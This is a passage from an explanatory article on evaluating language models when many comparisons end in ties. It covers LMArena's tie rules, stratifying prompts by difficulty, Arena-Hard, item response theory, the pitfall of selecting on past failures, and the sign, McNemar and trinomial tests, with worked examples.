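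| Glicko-2 | −0.1% | +0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.0% | +0.5% |

Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Of the 23 improvements in either overall accuracy or accuracy on wins and losses, 18 were statistically significant. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo gained most because it doesn't model uncertainty. That fits the earlier example, in which a single tie moved A's rating by 5.2 points no matter how many votes had already established the gap.

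In this experiment, skipping draws improved predictions of draws as well as predictions of wins and losses. Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry predicted a draw whenever the two expected results were closer than a set margin. Tang and colleagues tuned that margin for the ordinary procedure, which gave that procedure a slight advantage. They then tried a range of margins, and skipping draws gave better predictions of draws at every one.

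The gains are consistent but small. On the search data, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%, or about 10 more correct predictions per 1,000 votes. Elo gained most on the image data, rising from 42.80% to 45.07%, or 23 per 1,000. TrueSkill gained less than one per 1,000 on the search data. Always predicting the most common outcome would be right between a third and 40% of the time, so none of these systems predicts individual votes well. Most of the difficulty is with draws, since accuracy was between 60% and 70% when Tang and colleagues left them out.

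The more important finding for a leaderboard is that the draws could be dropped without harm. They made up over a third of the votes, and including them made most of the predictions slightly worse.

### Are draws about the models or the prompts?

Tang and colleagues think draws depend more on the prompt than on the two models. They base this partly on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 on very easy prompts and 1.35 on very objective ones. If 35% of comparisons normally end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 would raise that to about 48%. Draws were less common on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. At the other ratings, the ratio didn't differ significantly from 1.

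They also sorted all 106,000 text votes by the gap between the two models' ratings. The risk ratio for draws stayed close to 1 in the 90% of votes with the smallest gaps. Draws were slightly rarer in the 10% with the largest gaps, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both predict fewer ties as the rating gap widens, but the predicted decline is tiny over small gaps. If equally strong language models tie 35% of the time, then at a gap of 63 points, the span of the top ten in LMArena's example, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 34.0% ties and Davidson's predicts 34.6%. At 200 points they predict 26% and 32%, which is 24% and 10% fewer ties than between equally strong models. So although the curve that Tang and colleagues found seems to refute both models, Davidson's could produce one much like it if most of the gaps in their data were modest. Rao and Kupper's model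 would be harder to reconcile with it.

The flat curve does undermine the weight that half-tie scoring gives to each draw. Even if Davidson's model is correct, and equal models tie 35% of the time, a tie is only 1.11 times as likely between equal models as between models 200 points apart. Ten ties in a row would raise the odds that two models are equal, rather than 200 points apart, by a factor of less than three, or about 17 under Rao and Kupper's model. Over the same ten ties, Elo with a K of 20 would cut a 200-point gap to 115 points.

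The evidence about prompts also has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 rated how difficult each prompt looked, which may differ from how often the two competing models answered it well. Two strong models can saturate a prompt that looks hard and both fail one that looks trivial. The groups are also fairly small, because the 3,000 prompts are spread over six ratings.

Pooling all draws probably hides part of the effect. In the large Arena log, "tie" and "both are bad" votes were about equally common. Very easy prompts should produce more "tie" votes and fewer "both are bad" votes, and these changes partly cancel in a combined rate. If very easy prompts had half the usual share of "both are bad" votes, "tie" votes would have to be more than twice as common as usual for the combined rate to be 1.37 times its usual level. Analyzing the two kinds of vote separately would settle this and also show whether hard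 prompts produce draws because both answers fail.

Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems account for the properties of prompts. Skipping draws is an easier first step, but it has the same limits as p. The decisive votes for different pairs also come from different prompts, so the gaps still won't add up exactly.

### What Arena does with ties now

As far as its published material shows, LMArena hasn't adopted a separate model for ties. LMArena says in its FAQ that it uses Bradley-Terry because the method is well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend with features such as style adjustment. In its announcement of Arena-Rank, LMArena says the package is the code behind all its leaderboards and contains plain Bradley-Terry and a version with extra features. The package's example passes the votes column straight to plain Bradley-Terry, with no setting for ties.

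The most likely rule is half a win for each side, because that is what Arena's earlier code did. According to Clayton, the original version made two copies of every vote and, for a draw, counted one as a win for A and the other as a win for B. Clayton's faster version gives every vote a default value of 0.5 and changes it to 1 or 0 only if the voter chose A or B, so "both are bad" counts exactly like "tie".

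Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of 128,287 of these comparisons, instead codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. The 0 makes sense as a record that neither model satisfied the voter. But in a Bradley-Terry fit, one model's loss is the other's win, so using these values unchanged would count every "both bad" vote as a loss for the model listed first.

If Arena-Rank still counts a draw as half a win, the votes Arena has collected from direct chats since May 2026 have widened the gaps between its ratings. In the earlier example, where a model has a p of 70% and direct chats supply a fifth of all votes, the gap grows from 91 points to 102. If Arena-Rank ignored draws, the gap would be 147 points with or without the votes from direct chats.

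## Does splitting prompts by difficulty recover the hidden difference?

The rules for ties and the rating models described so far use only the votes. An evaluator can also use the prompts, by sorting them by difficulty before anyone votes and calculating a separate win rate for each group. If saturated prompts were hiding a difference, it should appear among the harder prompts, and it often does. But in some of the best-known leaderboard examples, the models that looked equal had opposite strengths that cancelled out in the average.

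### Three strata, two mixes

Statisticians call each group a stratum. The evaluator labels every prompt, counts wins, losses and ties in each stratum, and then either reports the strata separately or combines them in stated proportions. Suppose a developer compares two versions on 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard prompts:

| Stratum | Wins | Losses | Ties | W | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
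| Easy | 5 | 5 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 24 | 16 | 60 | 54% | 60% |
| Hard | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 75% |
| All | 89 | 41 | 170 | 58% | 68% |

The 58% in the last row describes users who divide their requests equally between the three strata, and there may be no such users. To estimate W for a real group, the developer multiplies each stratum's W by its share of that group's requests and adds the results. If casual users ask 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard questions, their W is

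0.80 × 50% + 0.15 × 54% + 0.05 × 70% = 51.6%

For an engineering firm with 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard requests, it is

0.10 × 50% + 0.30 × 54% + 0.60 × 70% = 63.2%

The two win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 11 and 94 points, though both come from the same 300 votes. Each is correct for users whose mix of easy and hard prompts matches the one used to calculate it, so a reweighted win rate should be reported with its mix.

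The developer has to reweight the wins and losses before computing the decisive win rate, p, because p can't be averaged this way. For the casual users, reweighting gives 10.6 wins and 7.4 losses per 100 prompts, so p is 59%. Averaging the three values of p gives only 53%, because the easy stratum gets 80% of the weight even though few of its comparisons are decisive.

Stratifying also lets the developer choose how many votes to collect at each difficulty level. A random sample of 300 casual prompts would contain about 15 hard ones, too few to draw firm conclusions about them. Here the developer collected 100 hard prompts and corrected for the excess afterwards.

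Dilution still occurs within each stratum. If 10 of the 20 ties on hard prompts came from saturated prompts mislabelled as hard, W on the other 90 prompts would be 72%.

### Llama 3 and the hard prompts of 2024

In spring 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B was about level with five leading models on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS took 1,000 battles between Llama 3 and the top three models and had GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. As prompts met more of the criteria, Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s to the low 40s in percent.

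Dilution alone can't move a win rate from one side of 50% to the other, so Llama 3 was ahead on one kind of prompt and behind on another. In a larger sample of battles, about 27% of prompts counted as hard. If Llama 3 won 42% of those, it needed to win only 53% of the rest to reach 50% overall.

The results by topic fit this reading. Llama 3 did best on brainstorming and writing, such as the first chapter of a novel, and worst on mathematics and translation. But its lead on simple prompts may come partly from style. LMSYS found its answers friendlier and more conversational than competing models' answers, and somewhat more so in the battles it won. If voters prefer friendly answers, Llama 3 would get more than half the votes on prompts that both models handled well. This is the forced-choice problem with q above 50%. LMSYS describes the difference between won and lost battles as small, so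 style probably explains only part of the lead.

Later that month, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, used the criteria to build a separate leaderboard. They had Llama 3 70B label more than a million prompts and kept those that met at least six criteria, about 20% of them. "Hello" meets none, "what is cake" meets one, and a request to solve a standard integral step by step meets six. On the hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B, which had matched an early GPT-4 across all English prompts, dropped well below it.

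Li and colleagues also capped the most common 0.1% of prompts at 25 copies each, because so many first-time visitors typed a greeting. This removed 8.6% of all votes. If all of those votes had been ties, removing them would have increased each model's lead by about 9%, for example from 10 points to 10.9.

The gap between the two models was still present in October 2025, when LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) rated Claude 3 Opus at 1324 on hard prompts and Llama 3 70B at 1275, each with a margin of error of about five points. This 49-point gap means Opus would win 57% of the time.

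### Arena-Hard: a test made only of hard prompts

A leaderboard category filters votes that visitors have already cast, so a developer who wants to test an unreleased version needs a fixed set of prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues built one, Arena-Hard-Auto, from 200,000 Arena queries. They removed duplicates, long conversations and languages other than English, which left 75,000 queries in more than 4,000 topics. Two models then scored the queries on the seven criteria, the cheaper one first. Li and colleagues drew the final 500 prompts from the roughly 500 topics that scored well.

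Before using the scores, they checked whether high-scoring prompts separated models. They sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three pairs of models, each with a clear favourite: GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large and Mixtral. In all three pairs, the favourite's win rate tended to rise with the score. Dilution would produce this pattern, in which one model is ahead throughout and its lead grows as easy prompts drop out.

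Li and colleagues then counted how many pairs among 20 leading models each benchmark could separate, meaning that the models' margins of error didn't overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs, while MT-Bench, an older test, separated 22.6%. Size could explain much of that difference, since MT-Bench has 160 prompts per model and Arena-Hard-Auto uses 1,000 judgements. AlpacaEval 2.0, with 800 prompts not selected this way for difficulty, separated 83.2%, so the hard prompts gained about four points over a test of similar size.

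### Arena Expert and a reversal

By mid-2025 the hard category had grown to more than a third of Arena's prompts. In November 2025 Arena added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which selects only 5.5% of prompts, based on their depth of reasoning and specificity.

The clearest example of its effect comes from LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses ratings from 1 December 2025:

| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
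| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Grok led Opus by five points in the general ratings, equivalent to winning 50.7% of the time. On expert prompts, Opus led by 105 points, equivalent to winning 64.7% of the time. LMArena reports that Opus gained 85 points on expert prompts and Grok lost 25, but the 110-point change in the gap between them is more reliable, because each set of ratings has an arbitrary zero point and only the gaps can be compared across sets.

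Dilution can't have put Grok in front either. If the two models had been level on the other 94.5% of prompts, Opus's advantage on expert prompts would have put it about six points ahead in the general ranking, which is a near-tie. To lead by five instead, Grok had to win about 51.6% of comparisons on the non-expert prompts, a slim margin that may be partly sampling error.

If the reversal is real, either the models have different strengths or the voters have different tastes. LMArena favours the second explanation, at least in part, and says experts expect more from these models. Arena's data can't settle this because visitors vote on their own prompts, so experts' prompts nearly always get experts' votes. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking the same specialists to judge both kinds of prompt.

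Models that reason at length before answering also tended to gain points in the expert ranking. Among 139 models, the median reasoning model gained 15 points, while the median non-reasoning model lost nine. Opus 4.5 was an exception, as its non-reasoning version gained 85 points and its reasoning version gained 52.

### Where the leaderboards stand in 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on all text prompts, using 9.24 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other. Opus 4.5 was 54th and Grok 4.1 was 69th, so Opus is now ahead of Grok in the general ranking too. One possible reason is that the mix of prompts changed. Since May, Arena has also counted votes from direct chats, which tend to contain harder requests. A shift towards a stratum where Opus is stronger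 would raise its overall rating even if its strength in every stratum stayed the same. New opponents and new voters could have had a similar effect.

Narrowing the prompts doesn't always spread the models out. Arena (2026) counts 3.09 million votes, a third of the total, in software and IT services, one of eight occupational categories that Arena introduced alongside Arena Expert. Carbon leads Argon there by one point, and the top fifteen models are within 22 points of each other. The category does separate some older models. Opus 4.5 is 45th and Grok 4.1 is 87th, nearly three times as many places apart as in the general ranking. But the category groups prompts by occupation, not difficulty, and the best models may all handle most software questions well.

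These categories can't simply be added back together. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, a category leaderboard applies the usual ranking method to a filtered set of conversations, and a message can belong to several categories or none. A hard coding question would count twice in a weighted sum of "hard" and "coding". Reweighting requires every prompt to belong to exactly one stratum.

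Even the expert stratum is becoming easier for the best models. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, looked only at battles between the 25 strongest models of each period. Voters rejected both answers in 17 to 20% of these battles before reasoning models appeared and in about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues found that this rate rose for pairs of models that never changed, so the leading models seem to have improved faster than voters' standards rose. Gostev also points out that users now bring harder requests than they did in 2023, so the prompts in a stratum can be quite different two years later even if its name stays the same.

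### How to tell which prompts are hard

All of this depends on the labels, and there are several ways to get them.

The cheapest way to sort prompts by difficulty is to ask a model to rate each one, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested such ratings on a large reading and writing exam whose questions already had difficulty levels based on data. The best rater, also GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large errors count more than small ones. Every model had trouble recognising hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

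The exam measured difficulty for people, so GPT-5.4's low ratings may be roughly right for models like GPT-5.4. They would still be a problem in a comparison over several releases, because a developer who upgraded the labelling model would see the hard stratum shrink even though the prompts were the same.

Counting criteria is easier to check, because a reader can look at a prompt and dispute whether it meets each one. But the count describes only the prompt, not how models perform on it. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" meets four of the seven criteria in Li and colleagues' examples, more than many prompts on which models differ. Some criteria also separate prompts very little, since about 88% of the 75,000 queries counted as real-world applications. Only 0.2% met all seven criteria.

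Models make mistakes when they apply the criteria, too. In 2025 LMArena replaced its labelling model, Llama 3 70B, with the newer DeepSeek V3. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compares both with reference labels from four larger models:

| Category and labeller | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard, Llama 3 | 77% | 49% |
| Hard, DeepSeek V3 | 79% | 60% |
| Instruction following, Llama 3 | 57% | 89% |
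| Instruction following, DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 70% |

Precision is the share of labelled prompts that deserve the label, and recall is the share of deserving prompts that get it. LMArena's precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that about 41% of the test prompts were hard. Llama 3 would have labelled 26% of them hard and DeepSeek 31%. On the same prompts, the share labelled as instruction following would have halved, from 28% with Llama 3 to 14% with DeepSeek. LMArena reports that the share of hard prompts also rose in its live data while the share of instruction-following prompts fell, and it attributes the fall largely to the new labeller.

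Errors like these also shrink the measured difference between strata. Suppose a new version has a W of 70% on the truly hard prompts and 50% on all others. With DeepSeek's labels, 21% of the prompts in the "hard" stratum aren't hard, and 24% of the remaining prompts are. The measured W would be 65.8% in the "hard" stratum and 54.8% in the remainder, so a true difference of 20 points would measure as 11 points.

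LMArena handled another label change better. In October 2025 it tightened the rule for its coding category to exclude prompts that only resembled code, such as formatted text, and applied the new rule to all earlier votes. The category became smaller, but its old and new ratings still cover the same kind of prompt.

The most direct evidence of a prompt's difficulty is how often models have failed it. An evaluator can run each prompt several times on several older models and sort the prompts by failure rate. This is possible with a fixed test set but not with a public arena. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a database of Arena votes, notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. Two answers and one vote per prompt are not enough to estimate its failure rate.

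### Item response theory

A prompt's raw failure rate depends on which models were tested. A prompt that weak models fail half the time is easier than one that strong models fail half the time. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. As *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

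P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 95% when ability is three units above difficulty, and to 99.3% at five units. The formula has the same shape as Bradley-Terry, with the prompt in place of the opponent. A more flexible version multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value, a, which is high for questions that sharply separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

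The model can also be used to calculate how much information each prompt provides about ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this approach to language models and finds a question most informative when its difficulty is close to the language model's ability. In the Rasch model, the information is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the language model succeeds. This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0066 when the language model succeeds 99.3% of the time, so measuring ability with the same precision would take about 38 times as many of the easier prompts.

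Now take an old version with an ability of 2 and a new one with an ability of 3. Suppose that the judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and otherwise declares a tie, and that the two versions' errors on a given prompt are independent:

| Difficulty | Old correct | New correct | New wins | Old wins | Ties | W | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 50.6% | 73% |
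| 2.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% | 62.2% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 50.6% | 73% |

Prompts that are far too hard dilute W exactly as much as prompts that are far too easy. Keeping only the hardest prompts may therefore just replace ties on easy prompts with ties on hard ones, so the best stratum is the one whose difficulty is near the versions' own level.

The decisive win rate is the same in every row. The odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − b), and dividing the new version's odds by the old version's cancels b, which leaves

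wins / losses = e^(θ_new − θ_old)

If the Rasch model were true, p would already contain the hidden difference, and sorting by difficulty would add nothing except to W. Adding a discrimination value a for each prompt makes the size of p vary, but the stronger version is still ahead on every prompt where a is positive. Neither the Rasch model nor this extension can produce the reversal between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, which requires at least two kinds of ability or judges who differ between strata.

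A difficulty scale fitted to mathematics and programming would not predict which models fail a test described in Gostev's talk. The test has about 155 nonsensical questions, one of which asks how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency comes from its indentation style. A good answer rejects the question. Recent Claude models usually rejected the questions, while the GPT and Gemini models in the test went along with about half of them. Giving a model more time to reason sometimes made its answers worse. An evaluator would need a separate stratum for such prompts.

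### How chess programmers dealt with draws

Chess engine developers faced the same saturation and responded by changing the starting positions. Volunteers for Stockfish, a free engine, test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one over thousands of games. From balanced openings, two engines of this strength draw most of their games, so a small improvement takes a very long time to detect. The testers therefore adopted unbalanced openings, in which one side starts with a clear advantage that may or may not be enough to win.

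To keep this fair, the engines play each opening twice and swap sides. Suppose the new version wins 60% of the games in which it has the advantage, the old version wins 50% of the games in which it does, and all other games are draws. The new version wins a pair of games when it wins with the advantage and the old version doesn't, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs. The old version wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of pairs. Half the pairs are now decisive, and the new version's p is 60%.

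An opening on the border between a win and a draw works like a prompt whose difficulty matches the versions' ability, and it has the same drawback. An improvement measured from unbalanced openings looks larger than it would in ordinary games, just as the engineering firm's 63.2% is too high for casual users. Stockfish's developers mainly want to know whether to accept a change, so the inflated size matters little to them. A company that advertises its win rate would have to adjust it to its users' mix of prompts.

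### The selection trap

The prompts that the old version got wrong are the obvious source of hard prompts, but using them carelessly makes the new version look better even if it hasn't improved.

Take 1,000 prompts and two identical versions, each of which fails a random 10% of prompts on any run. The old version fails 100 of them. The developer keeps those 100 and gives them to the new version, which fails about 10, and reports that the new version fixed 90% of the known failures. Here is what happened on the full set, if a correct answer always beats an incorrect one:

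| Prompts | New wins | Old wins | Ties | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version failed (100) | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95% |
| Old version succeeded (900) | 0 | 90 | 810 | 45% |
| All (1,000) | 90 | 90 | 820 | 50% |

The 90 new failures are among the prompts that the developer discarded. The old version happened to do badly on the selected prompts, so any second attempt would look better, even one by the old version. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

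The simplest remedy is therefore to run the old version again on the selected prompts and compare the new version with the fresh answers. Some failures come from lasting weaknesses and others from bad luck. If the new version fixes 55 of the 100 failures and a second run of the old version fixes 35, then only 20 are improvements. A developer who compared the new version with the original failures would claim all 55. Safety tests built from past failures can overstate improvement in the same way.

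Selecting prompts on both versions' results also removes the bias. In the example, 190 prompts had at least one failure. Each version wins 90 of these and the other 10 are ties, so W is 50%. The developer has to run both versions on the whole set, but a judge then needs to compare only 190 pairs of answers. The developer could also choose prompts that a third model fails, as long as that model isn't closely related to one of the two versions. If it is, the prompts will tend to be ones on which the related version is weak.

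### Scores that counted only recoveries

Arena made a related mistake in its ratings of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It bases these ratings on users' reactions and other signals in the sessions instead of votes between two answers. One rating, Steerability, measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction, and another, Bash Recovery, counted how many turns a model took to recover from a command-line error. Both included only cases where something had gone wrong.

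This gives each model its own stratum, made up of its own errors. Suppose that over 1,000 turns, agent A makes 100 mistakes and fixes 80 of them when corrected, while agent B makes 10 and fixes 7:

| Agent | Mistakes | Fixed | Recovery rate | Left unfixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 70% | 3 |

A has the better recovery rate, although its users had to correct it ten times as often and were left with nearly seven times as many unfixed mistakes. B's few mistakes may also be the hardest to fix, because it avoided the easy ones.

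Arena corrected Steerability on 30 September 2026. The score now covers every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time, and repeated corrections lower the score more than a single one. On 12 October Arena replaced Bash Recovery with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, and many models changed rank. At the same time, Arena began using a model instead of simple rules to decide what counts as a failure, so the new rankings reflect better error detection as well as the switch to counting failures per command.

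Sorting prompts by difficulty avoids this problem only if the difficulty labels don't depend on how either version being compared performed. Labels based on a prompt's wording meet this condition, as do labels based on failure rates from unrelated models. Recovery rates are still worth publishing alongside error counts, because a user whose agent deletes the wrong file will want to know how often it can fix such mistakes.

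## How many prompts does it take to detect a difference when most comparisons tie?

When most comparisons tie, the win rate can be near 50% even if the decisive comparisons are strong evidence that the two versions aren't equally good. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts, and the judge declares 970 ties, prefers the new version 22 times and prefers the old one 8 times. The win rate W is 50.7%. But if each version were equally likely to win a decisive comparison, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen only about 1.6% of the time.

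The same W can also be almost no evidence of a difference. If the judge had to name a winner every time and the new version won 507 to 493, W would again be 50.7%, but two equal versions would produce a split at least that uneven 68% of the time. Both results have a surplus of 14 wins, but only 30 votes could have gone either way in the first, compared with 1,000 in the second.

### The sign test and McNemar's test

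The 1.6% comes from the sign test, which drops the ties and treats every decisive comparison as the toss of a fair coin. Its p-value (unrelated to the decisive win rate p) is the chance of a result at least this uneven, in either direction, if the coin really is fair:

p-value = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 30 tosses) = 2 × 8,656,937 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. John Arbuthnot used the sign test in 1710 to argue from the births of boys and girls that divine providence was at work.

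McNemar's test, from 1947, does the same job for pass-or-fail scores. If two versions answer the same 1,000 questions, the test ignores every question that both pass or both fail. It compares the 22 that only the new version passes with the 8 that only the old one passes:

z = (22 − 8) / √(22 + 8) = 2.56

This z is the surplus of wins divided by its standard error, the typical size of a surplus produced by chance. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, and 2.56 gives a p-value of 0.011. Tang and colleagues used this test to get the significance levels they reported for skipping draws, marking each rating system's predictions right or wrong.

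The two p-values differ because the z formula replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve. The exact calculation is safer but too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave a false alarm in 2.0% of cases on average and the z formula in 4.3%, though the formula's rate sometimes went slightly over 5%. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never went over 5%. For the 22 to 8 split, it gives a p-value of 0.011. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses mid-p for small tests with right-or-wrong scores.

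The number of decisive comparisons limits whether an evaluator can detect a difference. On the exact test, five wins and no losses give a two-sided p-value of 0.063, so a test set that produces only five decisive comparisons can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if it has a million prompts.

A small p-value can accompany a small improvement. In the example, the net win rate is 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.5, and the decisive win rate is 73%, with an interval of 54% to 88%. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the new version is better, but much less sure how much better it is.

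### What saturation costs

The sample size follows from the same ratio of surplus to noise. Let d = p − ½, so that d is 0.2 for a version that wins 70% of decisive comparisons. Suppose first that every saturated prompt ends in a recorded tie. Out of N prompts, N(1 − s) are decisive, and the expected surplus of wins over losses is 2dN(1 − s). Each decisive comparison moves the surplus by one in either direction, so its standard error is about √(N(1 − s)). Ties add nothing to either quantity. Dividing gives

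signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 2d√(N(1 − s))

If a judge must choose and tosses a coin on saturated prompts, the expected surplus is the same, but now all N votes add noise. The standard error rises to √N, and the ratio falls to

2d(1 − s)√N

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the ratio needs to be about 2.8, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck. Solving for N gives

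ties recorded: N ≈ 1.96 / (d²(1 − s))

coin flips: N ≈ 1.96 / (d²(1 − s)²)

For a version with a p of 70%, the number of prompts is:

| Saturated share (s) | Ties recorded | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 49 | 49 |
| 50% | 98 | 196 |
| 80% | 245 | 1,225 |
| 90% | 490 | 4,900 |
| 95% | 980 | 19,600 |
| 99% | 4,900 | 490,000 |

At s = 90%, saturation multiplies the number of prompts needed by 10 if the judge can declare ties, and by 100 if it can't. Most real judges will fall between the two. If a judge picks arbitrary winners on a tenth of the saturated prompts and declares ties on the rest, saturation multiplies the number by 19.

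The 1,000-prompt example fits the formula. With s = 97% and d = 0.233, the ratio is 2 × 0.233 × √30 = 2.56, the same as McNemar's z. Under forced choice, with ties decided by coin flips, it would be 0.44. If the true decisive win rate is 73%, an evaluator needs about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the evaluator in the example, who detected it with 1,000, had a somewhat lower chance of doing so. Forced choice would require 40,000 prompts for the same 80% chance.

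Planning calculations like these also work on real data. For three pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated how many prompts McNemar's test should need to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It then drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair, and the test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of them.

Tie rates as high as 97% are normal on tests with answer keys. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between models and found that it follows a simple rule on most tests. The rule implies that two closely matched models with accuracy A differ on about A(1 − A) of the questions, which is 25% at 50% accuracy, 9% at 90%, and 2.9% at 97%. The rule comes from right-or-wrong scores, so it may not hold for judges' preferences.

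### Are ties evidence?

The sign test gives 22 wins and 8 losses the same p-value whether there were 970 ties or none. Many statisticians have found that hard to accept and have proposed several ways to include the ties in the analysis.

In 1946 Dixon and Mood recommended adding half the ties to the wins and testing the total as if every comparison had been a coin toss. In the example, this gives 507 wins out of 1,000 and raises the p-value to 0.68, because the test assumes random variation that the ties don't contribute. An evaluator who puts an ordinary margin of error around W, as if it came from a poll of 1,000 voters, makes the same mistake. Another proposal was to assign each tie to one side at random, but Putter and Hemelrijk proved in the 1950s that dropping the ties is always better. This is another reason not to make an indifferent judge choose.

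*A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) offers another way to keep the ties. Its test compares the observed number of wins minus losses with the values expected if every prompt had the observed chance of a tie and was otherwise equally likely to produce a win or a loss. The null hypothesis, that a random prompt is as likely to produce a win as a loss, is equivalent to the sign test's, that a decisive comparison is equally likely to go either way. But the sign test takes the number of ties as given, while the trinomial test allows for a different number if someone repeated the experiment.

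With 1,000 prompts this hardly matters, since the trinomial p-value for the example is about 0.014. It matters more in tiny samples. For example, six wins, three ties and one loss are significant on the one-sided trinomial test but not on the sign test. Bian and colleagues simulated sets of ten comparisons, each with a 45% chance of a win, a 5% chance of a loss and a 50% chance of a tie. The trinomial test detected the difference 53% of the time and the sign test 35%.

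Much of the trinomial test's advantage seems to arise because the exact sign test is conservative, not because the ties carry information. When wins and losses were equally likely and half the comparisons tied, the false positive rate was only 1.3% for the sign test and 3.3% for the trinomial test, against a nominal limit of 5%. Six wins and one loss are also significant under the mid-p version of the sign test, which ignores ties. Bian and colleagues also prove that the trinomial test is at least as powerful as the sign test in large samples, but the proof requires a condition under which both tests detect the difference less than half the time. For test sets of hundreds or thousands of prompts, there is little reason to prefer one test over the other.

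Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019) disagree more fundamentally in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, arguing that in most applications a tie is evidence of no change, so more ties should make a result less significant. In their main example, a drug raised the heart rate of 15 patients, lowered it in 3 and left it unchanged in 2. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.0075 no matter how many patients were unchanged. Their alternative, a test of the median patient, gives 0.022 with 2 unchanged patients and 0.57 with 12.

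The null hypothesis of this median test is that neither outcome happens in more than half of all cases. When comparing two model versions, the test could detect a difference only if one version won more than half of all prompts, which is impossible when more than half tie. In the 22-to-8 example, the test would correctly show no difference on the typical prompt. Dey and colleagues accept that ties are irrelevant if the researcher wants to know which direction of change is more common. A developer choosing between two versions usually wants to know that, so the sign test is the better default.

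The cause of the ties matters too. Bian and colleagues cite the statistician Wittkowski's argument that ties carry no useful information if they are inherent in what is being measured, but should be counted if they come from rounding. Two correct answers about Australia's capital are a tie of the first kind, while a coarse grading scale produces ties of the second kind.

### Votes that aren't independent

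All these tests assume that the comparisons are independent. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons were 500 prompts with two judges each, and the judges always agreed. The 22 wins would then come from 11 prompts and the 8 losses from 4. An exact sign test on 11 wins and 4 losses gives a p-value of 0.12, so the result is no longer significant.

The simplest remedy is to combine all votes on a prompt before testing. *mimeo* (2026), a test of instructions distilled from experts' writing, has each judge compare every pair in both orders and averages the two verdicts into one score, so a win plus a tie favours the winner. The sign test then counts each pair once and drops pairs whose score is exactly even.

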